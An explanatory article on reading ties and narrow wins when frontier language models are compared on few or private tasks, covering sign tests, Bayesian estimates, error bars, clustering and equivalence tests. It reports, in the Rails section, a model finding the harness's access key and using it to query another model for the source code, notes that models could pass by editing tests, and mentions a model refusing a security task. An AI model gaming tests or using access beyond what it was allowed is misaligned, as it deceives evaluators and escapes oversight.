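# Comparing frontier language models on a few private tasks: how to read ties, narrow wins and undisclosed test sets

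## What a win, a tie and a private task are

A head-to-head comparison of two language models gives both the same problems and counts how often each does better. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their makers announce each new model with its scores on benchmarks, standard sets of problems marked in a fixed way. Developers and companies often want a test that is closer to their own work or independent of the maker, so they write a few problems, keep them secret and publish the result. The result is often a tie or a narrow win for one model. The conclusions it supports depend on the number of problems and on how much a reader can find out about them.

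Two comparisons from 2026 are typical. In June, during the week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Ali Khallad tested the model on four bugs from real web projects (*I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen*). Khallad rebuilt each bug as a small broken application. The model worked on a clean copy of the project from a bug report like one a tester would write, which described symptoms but named no files. Khallad kept the tests that decided the outcome out of that copy until the model had finished. The tests then ran the application in a real browser and checked what appeared on the screen, so any correct repair could pass. A repair that broke something else failed, and there was no partial credit.

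Fable 5 had one attempt at each bug and fixed three. Khallad put each result beside one earlier model's result on the same bug.

| Bug | Khallad's rating | Fable 5 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page frame resets during navigation | Medium | Pass, 286 s | Claude Opus 4.7: pass, 179 s |
| Delivery log wrongly reports success | Medium | Pass, 192 s | GPT-5.5: pass, 206 s |
| Bursts of events lose some events | Hard | Pass, 227 s | GPT-5.5: fail, 847 s |
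| Two glitches in drag and drop | Extreme | Fail, 966 s | Claude Sonnet 4.6: fail, 400 s |

In the other comparison, from September, Nate Herk, who makes videos about AI tools, spent 100 hours testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 15 scenarios, some technical and some creative. Astra won ten of them, according to AInauten News' *ChatGPT 6 Astra Defeats Fable 5.1 in 10 of 15 Test Scenarios* (2026). Astra did well at structured work such as operating a web browser, and cost less. AInauten News warned that ten wins out of fifteen is not solid evidence while the setup and full results remain unpublished.

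### Counting wins and ties

A task is one problem that a model attempts and someone scores, such as a bug to fix. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. When two models attempt the same task, model A wins if it scores higher than model B, loses if it scores lower, and ties if the scores are the same. A task is decisive if the two scores differ.

By these definitions, Khallad's table contains one win for Fable 5, three ties and no losses. But the opponent changes from row to row. Fable 5 has a win and a tie against GPT-5.5, and one tie each against Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. These are far too few results to rank Fable 5 against any of them, and Khallad used the earlier results only to gauge how hard the bugs were.

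The last row also shows that a tie can depend on the scoring rule. The post's headline on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, said that Fable 5 had missed a bug that Sonnet 4.6 caught, but both models fail that task in Khallad's table. The task had two separate glitches, so Sonnet 4.6 may well have fixed one and still failed. If so, a rule with partial credit would have turned the tie into a loss for Fable 5.

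With graded scores, ties also depend on rounding. Microsoft (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three software upgrades, with five runs each. On one upgrade, both models scored 98% after rounding, at $2.49 a run for Astra and $1.03 for Sonnet. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) consists of one large task, rewriting the live collaboration system of a real product. Claude Opus 4.8 narrowly won with 63 to GPT-5.5's 62.5, but half a point on one task is weak evidence that it is the better model, and GPT-5.5 was following a plan written by Claude Opus 4.7. To justify calling two such scores the same, a tester has to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will count as no difference, before looking at the data.

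### Three claims behind one headline

"Astra beat Fable 5.1 on 10 of 15 scenarios" can mean three things. The first is that Astra did better on those 15 scenarios in those runs, which is true if Herk scored fairly. The second is that Astra would also do better on further scenarios of the same kind. That is a prediction, and the number of tasks limits how far anyone should trust it. The third is that Astra is the better model overall. No calculation on the 15 results can establish that, because Herk did not draw the scenarios at random from everything people use models for.

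Other tests of the same two models show how large the last step is. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, and by 70 to 67 on the firm's index for coding agents. Both results are the reverse of Herk's. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* describes another small comparison that differed from Herk's, in which a second video maker gave the models four business jobs. That tester preferred Fable 5.1 for a slide deck and a sales letter and Astra for tax preparation, and found no clear winner on an audit of email subscriptions. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks. A tester who picks mostly browser automation will tend to get a different winner from one who picks mostly sales copy.

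Results also depend on the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits through which a model attempts a task. Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model does. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the test's default harness. A win is therefore a result for the model and its harness together. Khallad ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex, so differences between the tools may partly explain the one decisive result in that table.

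### Two sources of chance

Suppose the claim is the middle one, about further tasks of the same kind. Chance affects the result in two ways. The tester could have chosen other tasks, which would have changed the balance of wins (task-sampling uncertainty). A model can also pass a task once and fail it the next time, because its output is partly random (run-to-run variation).

A blogger's test from June 2026 illustrates the second. In *Claude Fable 5*, 3h4x (2026) gave Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ten short tasks and ran each model three times per task. Fable 5 passed all 30 runs and Opus 4.8 passed 22, which gives Fable 5 six wins and four ties when counted by task. Of the six tasks it lost, Opus 4.8 failed every run on one, a trick puzzle, and passed two runs out of three on each of the others. If 3h4x had kept only one run per task, picked at random, the test would have had as many runs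 per task as Khallad's had for each of its four bugs. Each of those five wins would then have had a two-in-three chance of becoming a tie. Fable 5 would have averaged 2.7 wins instead of six, and about one time in eight the trick puzzle would have been its only win.

3h4x adds that four of the eight failed runs contained the right answer in the wrong form. Some of Fable 5's lead therefore came from being better at following instructions about output, which may or may not matter to a reader.

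The standard treatment of both kinds of chance for language models is that of Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic. At the time most published scores came without any statement of uncertainty. Miller proposed to treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and to treat the average score as an estimate of what the model would score on the whole pool. The variance of that estimate, a measure of how far it would scatter if one repeated the whole exercise, is

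variance of the average score = (V + W/K) / n

where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, V is how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and W is the average run-to-run variance on a single task. More runs shrink only the W part. In Miller's worked example the scores are pass or fail and the difficulty of the tasks spreads evenly from impossible to trivial, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Going from one run to two then cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. What remains shrinks only with more tasks, so a hundred runs of Khallad's four bugs would still be a test of four bugs.

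The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Two of Khallad's four bugs are in a webhook console, a page that tracks automatic messages between programs, so a model that understands one has a head start on the other. Four related tasks provide less information than four unrelated ones. Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster and do not count as separate tasks.

Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range built by a method that covers the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The textbook 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average score to 1.96 above it. The standard error is the square root of the variance above.

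A paired comparison of two models is better than putting two such intervals side by side. It takes the difference between the models' scores on each task and analyses those differences. This removes the variation in task difficulty that the models share, which widens both intervals without bearing on which model is better. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is positive whenever the same tasks are hard for both models. In Miller's example, the two models' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance without extra data (the paper prints a cut of one third, which does not follow from its own figures). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Wang that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful,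 and a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

### The sign test

The simplest paired comparison uses nothing but the wins and losses. Suppose the two models are equally good on this kind of task, in the sense that each decisive task is as likely to go to one as to the other. The decisive tasks then behave like tosses of a fair coin. With n of them there are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of wins and losses. The number of sequences in which model A wins exactly k times is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of n. So

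probability of exactly k wins = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

To judge an observed result, one adds up the probabilities of that many wins or more, then doubles the sum, because an equally lopsided result for the other model would have been just as surprising. The outcome is a two-sided p-value. For Herk's comparison, if the other five scenarios all went to Fable 5.1, the sum runs over 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 wins:

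(3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 = 0.151, and doubled, 0.30

If ten people each compared two equally good models on 15 decisive tasks, about three would get a split of 10–5 or wider and could publish it as a win.

| Wins–losses | Decisive tasks | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 5–0 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 6–0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 8–2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 9–1 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 10–5 | 15 | 0.30 |
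| 12–3 | 15 | 0.035 |

Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Winning five out of five tasks does not meet that threshold. With 15 decisive tasks, a model needs at least 12 wins to meet it.

This is the sign test. For pass-or-fail results, it is identical to the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes this version, which counts the items that only the first model got right and those that only the second got right, ignores the rest, and compares the first count with what a fair coin would give. Many statistics packages replace the exact coin-toss sum with an approximation, the chi-squared distribution, which is unreliable for small counts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore uses the exact sum when fewer than 25 items are decisive. The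 sign test also works for graded scores, although it ignores the size of each difference. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses it anyway because its hypothesis concerned only which setup did better more often, and because the test assumes nothing about how the differences are distributed.

Ties can be dropped when judging which model is better, because a task that both models pass gives no evidence either way. They do matter for the size of the gap, since a 10–5 split is a large difference over 15 tasks but a tiny one over a thousand.

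Ties also matter for Herk's headline, since "10 of 15" leaves open whether Fable 5.1 won the other five scenarios or tied some of them. If the model that won 10 lost the other five, the p-value is 0.30. With three losses and two ties it is 0.09, with two losses and three ties 0.04, and with five ties 0.002. The headline is therefore consistent with anything from a result chance could easily produce to strong evidence of a difference. An extra column for ties in the published results would show which it is.

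Khallad's one decisive task gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible. The six wins and no losses that 3h4x recorded give 0.031, just under the 0.05 threshold. If one of the four ties had been a loss to Opus 4.8, the p-value would have been 0.125. Treating the 30 runs per model as 30 separate tasks would give about 0.005 in an ordinary comparison of the two totals, but this would overstate the evidence because each task was run three times.

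Some papers use a one-sided test, which skips the doubling. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) uses one to test whether its own method beats a rival. This is legitimate if the tester decided beforehand that only one direction was of interest. If the tester picks the direction after seeing who won, the p-value is half what it should be.

### A Bayesian reading of 10–5

A p-value of 0.30 means that if the models were equal, a result at least this lopsided would occur 30% of the time. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that the models are equal. Most readers want to know the chance that Astra really is better given the result, which requires a prior, a statement of what was plausible before the test.

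Let θ be the share of decisive tasks of this kind that Astra would win in the long run. The usual neutral choice is a uniform prior, under which every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After ten wins and five losses, the plausibility of each value is proportional to θ¹⁰(1 − θ)⁵. This is a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, each one more than the corresponding count. Its mean is 11/17, or about 65%. Under this prior, there is an 89.5% probability that θ is above one half, meaning that Astra would win more than half of such tasks.

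The figure of 0.895 sounds much better than "not significant", but both come from the same data. The p-value of 0.30 counts results at least this lopsided in either direction. Half of it, 0.15, covers those that favour Astra, and one minus 0.15 is 0.85, which is close to 0.895. The remaining gap arises because the two methods treat the exact 10–5 result differently. A buyer who must pick one of the two models now, for this kind of work and at equal cost, therefore has a reason to pick Astra. But the question is still open, because the 95% range for θ runs from 41% to 85%.

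The uniform prior also makes a 95% win rate on decisive tasks as likely as a 50% one, which is a strange assumption about the flagship models of two leading companies. Someone who expects the two to be close might use a Beta(20, 20) prior, which puts about 95% of its weight on win rates between 35% and 65%. In effect, this adds an imaginary earlier result of 19–19 to the data. The probability that Astra is ahead then falls from 0.895 to 0.75. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, which puts most of its weight between 40% and 60%, it falls to 0.68.

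How strong the prior should be is debatable. Two models with close overall scores can still split the decisive tasks unevenly. If two models pass 80% and 75% of a set of tasks and get different results on 15% of them, the better model alone passes 10% and the other alone passes 5%, so the decisive tasks split two to one. A sceptical prior centred on one half is easier to defend for a mixed set of scenarios like Herk's than for a narrow skill on which one model may have had special training.

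### How many tasks would be enough

One can turn the calculation round and ask how many decisive tasks a tester needs. Suppose that A truly wins 60% of them, and that the tester wants an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of getting a p-value below 0.05. A good approximation is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single task's result when the true win rate is 50%, and the square root of 0.24 is the standard deviation when it is 60%. The bracket is about 13.9 and its square about 194, so the tester needs roughly 195 decisive tasks. The same formula gives 47 for a true win rate of 70% and about 780 for 55%.

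These figures count only decisive tasks, so the total including ties is larger. In the example of the models at 80% and 75%, the stronger model wins twice as many decisive tasks as the weaker one, and about 70 decisive tasks would be enough. But only 15% of the tasks are decisive, so the tester would have to write about 460 tasks in all.

If A's true win rate is 60%, it has a 9% chance of getting the 12 wins it needs in a test with 15 decisive tasks. The other 91% of such tests would end in a "tie" or a "narrow win" that proves little, even though A is better. The 9% would also mislead, because 12 wins out of 15 is 80%, well above the true rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Card and colleagues on how tests that are too small exaggerate effects, and advises people to check a test's power before running it. More runs per task help somewhat. The guide also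 points to an example of Miller's in which increasing the number of responses lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2% to 7.5%.

### Error bars on a handful of results

Miller's formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that results need error bars but argue against calculating them this way for small tests. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, setting the model's true accuracy themselves, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Bell-curve intervals should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time, but did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, also contained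 it too rarely.

The problem is most obvious when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model passes every task, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if ten correct answers proved that the model never fails. If it passes nearly every task, the interval can extend past 100%. Leading models often score this high on short, familiar tasks. Testers call this the ceiling, where models solve nearly every task and the test can no longer separate them.

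Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, collects all the true rates that would not make the observed result too surprising. The Bayesian interval takes the middle 95% of the Beta distribution described above, with one added to the number of successes and one to the number of failures. They do not favour the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which never covers the truth less often than it should but is wider than it has to be. The four methods give these 95% ranges for the results above:

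| Result | Bell curve | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 bugs fixed (Khallad) | 33% to 117% | 30% to 95% | 28% to 95% | 19% to 99% |
| 10 of 15 scenarios won (Herk) | 43% to 91% | 42% to 85% | 41% to 85% | 38% to 88% |
| 10 of 10 tasks passed in every run (3h4x) | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a result of 10 out of 15, because all four ranges include 50%. The bell-curve range is wider than Wilson's, but it sits too high. The choice matters more for 10 out of 10, where the range can imply certainty or a model that might fail more than one task in four, depending on the method. None of the methods corrects for how the tester picked the tasks.

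### Why testers keep tasks private

Contamination is the leak of test questions or answers into a model's training data, which raises its score without improving its ability. Models train on vast amounts of text and code, much of it from the web, so public benchmarks tend to end up in the training data. A model may then recall the published fix for a bug instead of finding one. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, in a newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions this as a possible reason why models came close to 100% on SWE-bench, for years the standard test of bug fixing. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected its results on a hacking benchmark, and built a new version of the benchmark from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

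A private task is one whose text and answer nobody has published. Khallad never shows the code of the four bugs, citing contamination, because a benchmark that has leaked measures recall. But keeping tasks private also prevents anyone else from checking whether the tasks were fair, whether the answer key was right, or whether the tester left out tasks that contradicted the conclusion. How serious this problem is depends on how much the tester discloses about the rest of the test.

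- A held-out set is the unpublished part of a test whose other part is public. Outsiders can study the public questions and judge what the hidden ones are like. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, works this way and guards its hidden questions closely. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it declined to run them on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the data.
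- Some tests hide every scored task and publish a full description. Composite (2026) discloses that its test has five kinds of office-style problem with 20 hidden tasks of each kind, and publishes the computing limits with every score. DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, does much the same for its test of taking software apart, which consists of 1,572 tasks on 19 private programs.
- A single tester may describe the tasks in a sentence each, explain the scoring and list the result of every one, as Khallad did.
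- A tester may publish a total and little else. Herk's "10 of 15" reached most readers in this form.
- At the far end is the undisclosed evaluation, a result whose tasks, number of tasks or scoring rules readers never learn. Quotations from customers on launch pages are often of this kind.

Results for each task are the most useful thing a tester can disclose without giving the tasks away, because readers need them to compare models task by task. Chandrahas had only the total scores of nine models on MMLU, a public test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and so had to compare them as though each model had answered a different set of questions. After a correction for the 36 possible pairings of the nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, could have been chance. Results for each question might have shown that some of those three were real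 differences.

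## Equal totals on 21 Rails tasks

Agents on Rails tests how well language models repair and extend web applications built with Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for the programming language Ruby. The Rails Foundation, which promotes the framework, commissioned the test from the software consultancy Evil Martians (Rails Foundation, *Agents on Rails*, 2026). Anyone can inspect almost every part of the test, so readers can mostly set aside the question of trust and ask how much evidence its tasks provide.

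On September 2, 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the new model tied Claude Opus 5, until then the sole leader, for first place on the test. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported that each had passed 58 of 63 runs, one more than Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Runs passed | Cost of all 63 runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 (92%) | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
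| Claude Opus 5 | 58 (92%) | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 (90%) | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

The 63 runs are three attempts at each of 21 small tasks. All the tasks use Writebook, an application for publishing books online, and each is designed around one Rails feature that the task description doesn't name. They include fixing bugs, repairing security flaws, speeding up slow pages, adding small features and fixing a test suite that fails at random. According to *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev, Petrov and Turner, 2026), the testers build each task by applying a patch that plants a bug or removes a feature, then writing a solution and a set of tests. A run passes if the tests pass. The tests check how the application behaves, so a custom solution counts as much as one that uses the intended Rails feature.

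Every model uses the same simple agent program, with a command line as its only tool and reasoning effort at the maker's default. The harness cuts off the internet while the model works. It also restores the original test files before grading, because a model that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing anything, as Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) explain in another post in the series.

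The grading tests are hidden only from the model, and only during the run. The testers published the tasks in August, along with a transcript of every run, so anyone can check the grading or repeat the experiment. Publication also creates a growing risk of contamination. Fable 5.1 came out less than three weeks after the tasks did and probably had little chance to train on them, but models released next year will have had more.

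Reading the transcripts has already exposed one false result that no calculation on the total would have revealed. On a later set of harder tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash passed 22 of 60 runs at its maximum reasoning effort, enough for second place. When Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) read the runs, they found that the model had found the access key that connected it to the harness's model provider and had used the key to query a different model, one with web search, for the application's source code. It did this in 14 of the 22 passing runs. After the testers made the key inaccessible, the model passed 10 of 60.

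### Why 63 runs are not 63 observations

Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once and failed the other in all three attempts. That task accounts for three of its five failures. The third failure on it added little information, because the first two had already made it likely.

Survey statisticians measure this kind of repetition with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

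design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, where one run's result doesn't help predict another run of the same task, to 1, where all runs of a task have the same result and repeat runs add no information. In the notation of Miller's variance formula, ρ is V/(V + W), and the design effect is that formula rearranged. With three runs per task and a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. Dividing 63 by 2.2 gives 28.6, so the 63 runs provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

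Fable 5.1's results allow a rough check on the value of 0.6 for ρ. If its other two failures were on different tasks, the standard analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ is 0.58, which makes the 63 runs equivalent to 29 independent ones. If both were on the same task, the estimate is 0.79 and the equivalent number is 24. Both estimates depend heavily on one failed task, so neither is precise.

The correction widens the error bars by about half. The standard error of Fable 5.1's 92% would be 3.4 points if the runs were independent, but with 29 effective runs it is 5.1. In August, Kryukov and Petrov had already told readers to treat each score as 21 observations with about 5 points of noise either way. If that means one standard error, a 95% range is about 10 points either way. Fable 5 trails the two leaders by one run, or 1.6 points.

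Chance variation between runs could have turned the tie into a narrow win. In preliminary runs on the same tasks, Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the work, equivalent to 60 of 63 runs, which would have put it narrowly ahead. Kryukov and Petrov think it was unlucky in the official runs. Totals can also be very stable. GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was tested once under a code name and again under its real name, and passed 52 of 63 runs both times. But repeating the same tasks measures only the variation between runs, not how the totals would change with different tasks.

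### Why a tie is not evidence of equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal, and with few tasks it will usually fail to reject that assumption whether or not it is true. Suppose the differences between two models' scores on each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 21 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 0.25/√21 = 0.055, or 5.5 points. If one model were truly 5 points better, the test would fail to detect the difference about 85% of the time.

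An equivalence test assumes that two models differ by at least some margin Δ unless the data show otherwise. The tester first fixes this equivalence margin, then runs two one-sided tests, one against model A being worse than B by Δ or more and one against it being better by Δ or more. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the tester may call the models equivalent within that margin. In practice, the tester checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on its own side.

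For an observed difference of exactly zero, the smallest margin that 21 tasks can support is

Δ = 1.725 × 0.25/√21 = 0.094

The 1.725 comes from the t distribution, which replaces the normal distribution when the spread is estimated from a small sample. The resulting margin is about 9 points. That is larger than the gap between first and fifth place on the September leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol was fifth with 84%, and few people comparing models would call those two the same.

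The equivalence margin should be based on how large a difference would matter to the people using the models, not on what the data support. With a margin of 3 points, a tester would need about 190 tasks to demonstrate equivalence, even if the two scores came out equal. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating it when the models really are equal, the tester would need about 600 tasks.

The standard deviation of 0.25 is an assumption, but the published totals limit how far off it can be. Kryukov and Petrov write that both leaders failed the same task. If Opus 5 also failed it three times, each model has only two other failures, and their scores can differ on at most four tasks. The standard deviation is then at most 0.21 and the margin at most 8 points. The sign test gives a p-value of 1 for every possible arrangement of the failures.

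If the remaining failures matched exactly, the standard deviation and the margin of error would both be zero, even though 21 tasks can't prove two models identical. The same defect gives a perfect score an interval with no width. A more cautious calculation estimates the largest plausible share of tasks that one model always passes and the other always fails. If none of the 21 tasks is of that kind, such tasks could still make up as much as 13% of the pool, at 95% confidence.

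One of the 21 tasks reads like the report of a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kryukov and Petrov say in their first report that Fable 5 refused this task and failed all three runs. Fable 5.1 accepted the task and fixed every problem listed in it. On the other 20 tasks, Fable 5 passed 57 of 60 runs and Fable 5.1 passed no more than that, so the newer model's overall lead of one run comes entirely from the task that Fable 5 refused. A company that does security work would notice a large difference between the two models, but other companies might notice no difference in accuracy.

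The Bayesian counterpart of the equivalence test uses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, which the tester again fixes beforehand. It gives the probabilities that the true difference lies inside, above or below that region. With an observed difference of zero, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a flat prior, the probability that the two leaders are within 3 points of each other is 41%, rising to 63% for 5 points and 92% for 10. Someone who regards 5 points as negligible can therefore say that the models are probably equivalent, although there is still a 37% chance that one is better by more than 5 points.

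The Bayesian answer is more useful than "equivalence not shown", but it depends on the prior. A tester who starts out confident that two models are close will conclude from very little data that they are equivalent. *SELU* (Peña and Herbold, 2025), a test of about this size, compares 24 models on 22 tasks from the written side of software work, such as sorting bug reports. It uses the Bayesian signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, so one extreme task cannot dominate the result.

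### Where ties come from

Two models can tie on a task because it is too easy or too hard for both, because the scoring is too coarse to register a difference, or because they are equally good at it. Only the last is a reason to treat the models as interchangeable, and a total score does not show which one applies.

Models often tie at the maximum score on the Rails tasks. In the first round, all eight models passed six of the 21 tasks in every run, so those six could not separate any two models. Fable 5.1 passed every run of 18 or 19 tasks, so another model could have beaten it on only two or three. Kryukov and Petrov concluded that the small tasks were becoming too easy to distinguish the models and prepared larger ones.

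A July 2026 comparison has an even lower ceiling. In *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, Gjorgjievski (2026) connected the two models to 17 live business services, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Slack, and gave them 47 office and engineering tasks with known answers. Fable 5 solved all 47, and GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, solved 45. The models therefore tied on 45 tasks and Fable 5 won the other two, so the sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5.

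In one of the decisive tasks, the models had to find every file containing a secret key in a code repository. There were 130, and GLM-5.2 reported 120 of them as the complete list. In the other, they had to find customer requests that no support agent had answered publicly within 24 hours. GLM-5.2 examined every candidate and calculated the deadlines correctly, but listed the wrong requests. Gjorgjievski takes these two failures as evidence that open-weight models still fall short in checking their own work and judging unclear cases. The failures show how GLM-5.2 can go wrong, but two tasks and one model are weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

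The same 47 tasks provide much stronger evidence about speed, because completion times have no ceiling and rarely tie. Fable 5 was faster on 43 of them, and a sign test on the 43–4 split gives a p-value of about three in a billion. Fable 5 took 66 minutes in total, while GLM-5.2 took 116. Part of the difference may be due to the servers each model ran on, since anyone can host an open-weight model and some hosts are faster than others.

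Composio, which ran this comparison, sells software that connects AI agents to services of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that agents can do such work, but no obvious interest in which of the two models does better. Gjorgjievski's article describes only some of the tasks, so readers can't tell how many of the 45 ties were trivial.

A tie at the floor is a task that both models fail, like the one that both Rails leaders failed. Composio's *Claude Opus 5 vs Fable 5* reports another, from a test of 23 tasks with real accounts. Fable 5 passed 21 and Opus 5 passed 20, and both failed a task about a refund ledger. That leaves at most three tasks that only one model passed, two by Fable 5 and one by Opus 5, and the p-value is again 1.

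Harder tasks stop models from tying because they pass nearly everything, but can create more ties between models that fail most tasks. Kryukov and colleagues gave the two Rails leaders 20 feature requests for a larger application, Fizzy, with three runs each. At default effort, Fable 5.1 passed 19 of 60 runs and Opus 5 passed 15. At maximum effort, both passed 19. Much higher scores were possible, since GPT-6 Astra passed 53% of its runs at maximum effort. But Fable 5.1 failed the same requests at maximum effort as at default, and on the same checks.

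A tie in the middle of the scale, like this one or a tie at 65% on a set of office tasks, can also hide large differences in which tasks the models solved. Two models with 19 passes each might have solved the same six or seven requests or completely different ones. In the second case, a team using both models could complete about twice as many requests as with either alone. Only the results for each task would show which case applies.

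Coarse scoring produces ties by discarding information. Three pass-or-fail runs allow only four scores per task (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), and a single run allows two. GLM-5.2's list of 120 of the 130 files scored no higher than an empty answer would have. The Rails testers have since adopted a finer scale, according to Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*. A run that fails any required check still scores zero, but one that passes them all can earn further credit from optional checks, up to 1.0. The site now averages the runs of each task before averaging the tasks, which treats the task as the unit of evidence. A finer scale will break some ties, but this helps only if the optional checks measure something users care about.

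Real similarity is a plausible explanation when two models come from the same company, as the Rails leaders do. The best evidence for it would be matching results on many tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models. *fable 5 is back heres what changed*, from the commercial tester Mercor, comes closer to this. It compares Fable 5 with a later release of the same model that had additional safeguards. On 480 tasks of professional work, the new release scored 43.3% and the original 43.6%. If the task differences again have a standard deviation of 0.25, that many tasks can support a margin of about 2 points. But even a well-supported tie applies only to the kind of work tested. On Mercor's separate test of software engineering, the new release scored 50% at diagnosing faults from the records of running systems, down from 70% for the original.

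### Draws in human votes

The largest body of evidence on ties between language models comes from arena websites, where a user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and either picks the better answer or declares a draw. The sites turn these votes into ratings with methods borrowed from chess. In the best known, Elo, the expected score of model A against model B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

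where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. After the vote A's rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. If A leads by 100 points, E is 0.64, so a draw lowers A's rating by 0.14K and raises B's by the same amount. The method thus treats every draw as evidence that the two models are closer than their ratings suggest.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on about 160,000 votes in three public datasets, which cover text conversations, web search and questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. The researchers went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each one from the current ratings before updating them. They did this for Elo and three other rating systems, first in the usual way and then without changing ratings after a draw.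 They still predicted draws in both versions.

Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The gains were small, with average relative improvements ranging from 0.5% for TrueSkill to 3.0% for Elo. The largest was for Elo on the image questions, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out an equal number of votes at random did not help, so the gain was specific to draws.

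Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity, to find out what draws depend on. The easiest questions were 37% more likely to end in a draw, and the most objective ones 35% more likely. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, and even the pairs with the widest gaps drew only 4 to 11% less often. Draws in these votes are therefore better evidence about the question than about the models, although the evidence about difficulty relies on GPT-4.1's ratings and is clear only for the easiest questions.

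Arena voters judge by preference, and some probably declare a draw because they can't tell which answer is right. The Rails test has no voters, but easy tasks affect both in the same way. Adding ten tasks that every model passes would narrow the percentage gap between any two unequal scores without making the models more alike.

### When equal scores still support a choice

On the small Rails tasks, Fable 5.1 cost $75 to Opus 5's $120 and took little more than half the time per run. If the accuracy results favour neither model, the lower price is a good reason for a buyer to prefer Fable 5.1 for such work, even without proof that the two models are equal.

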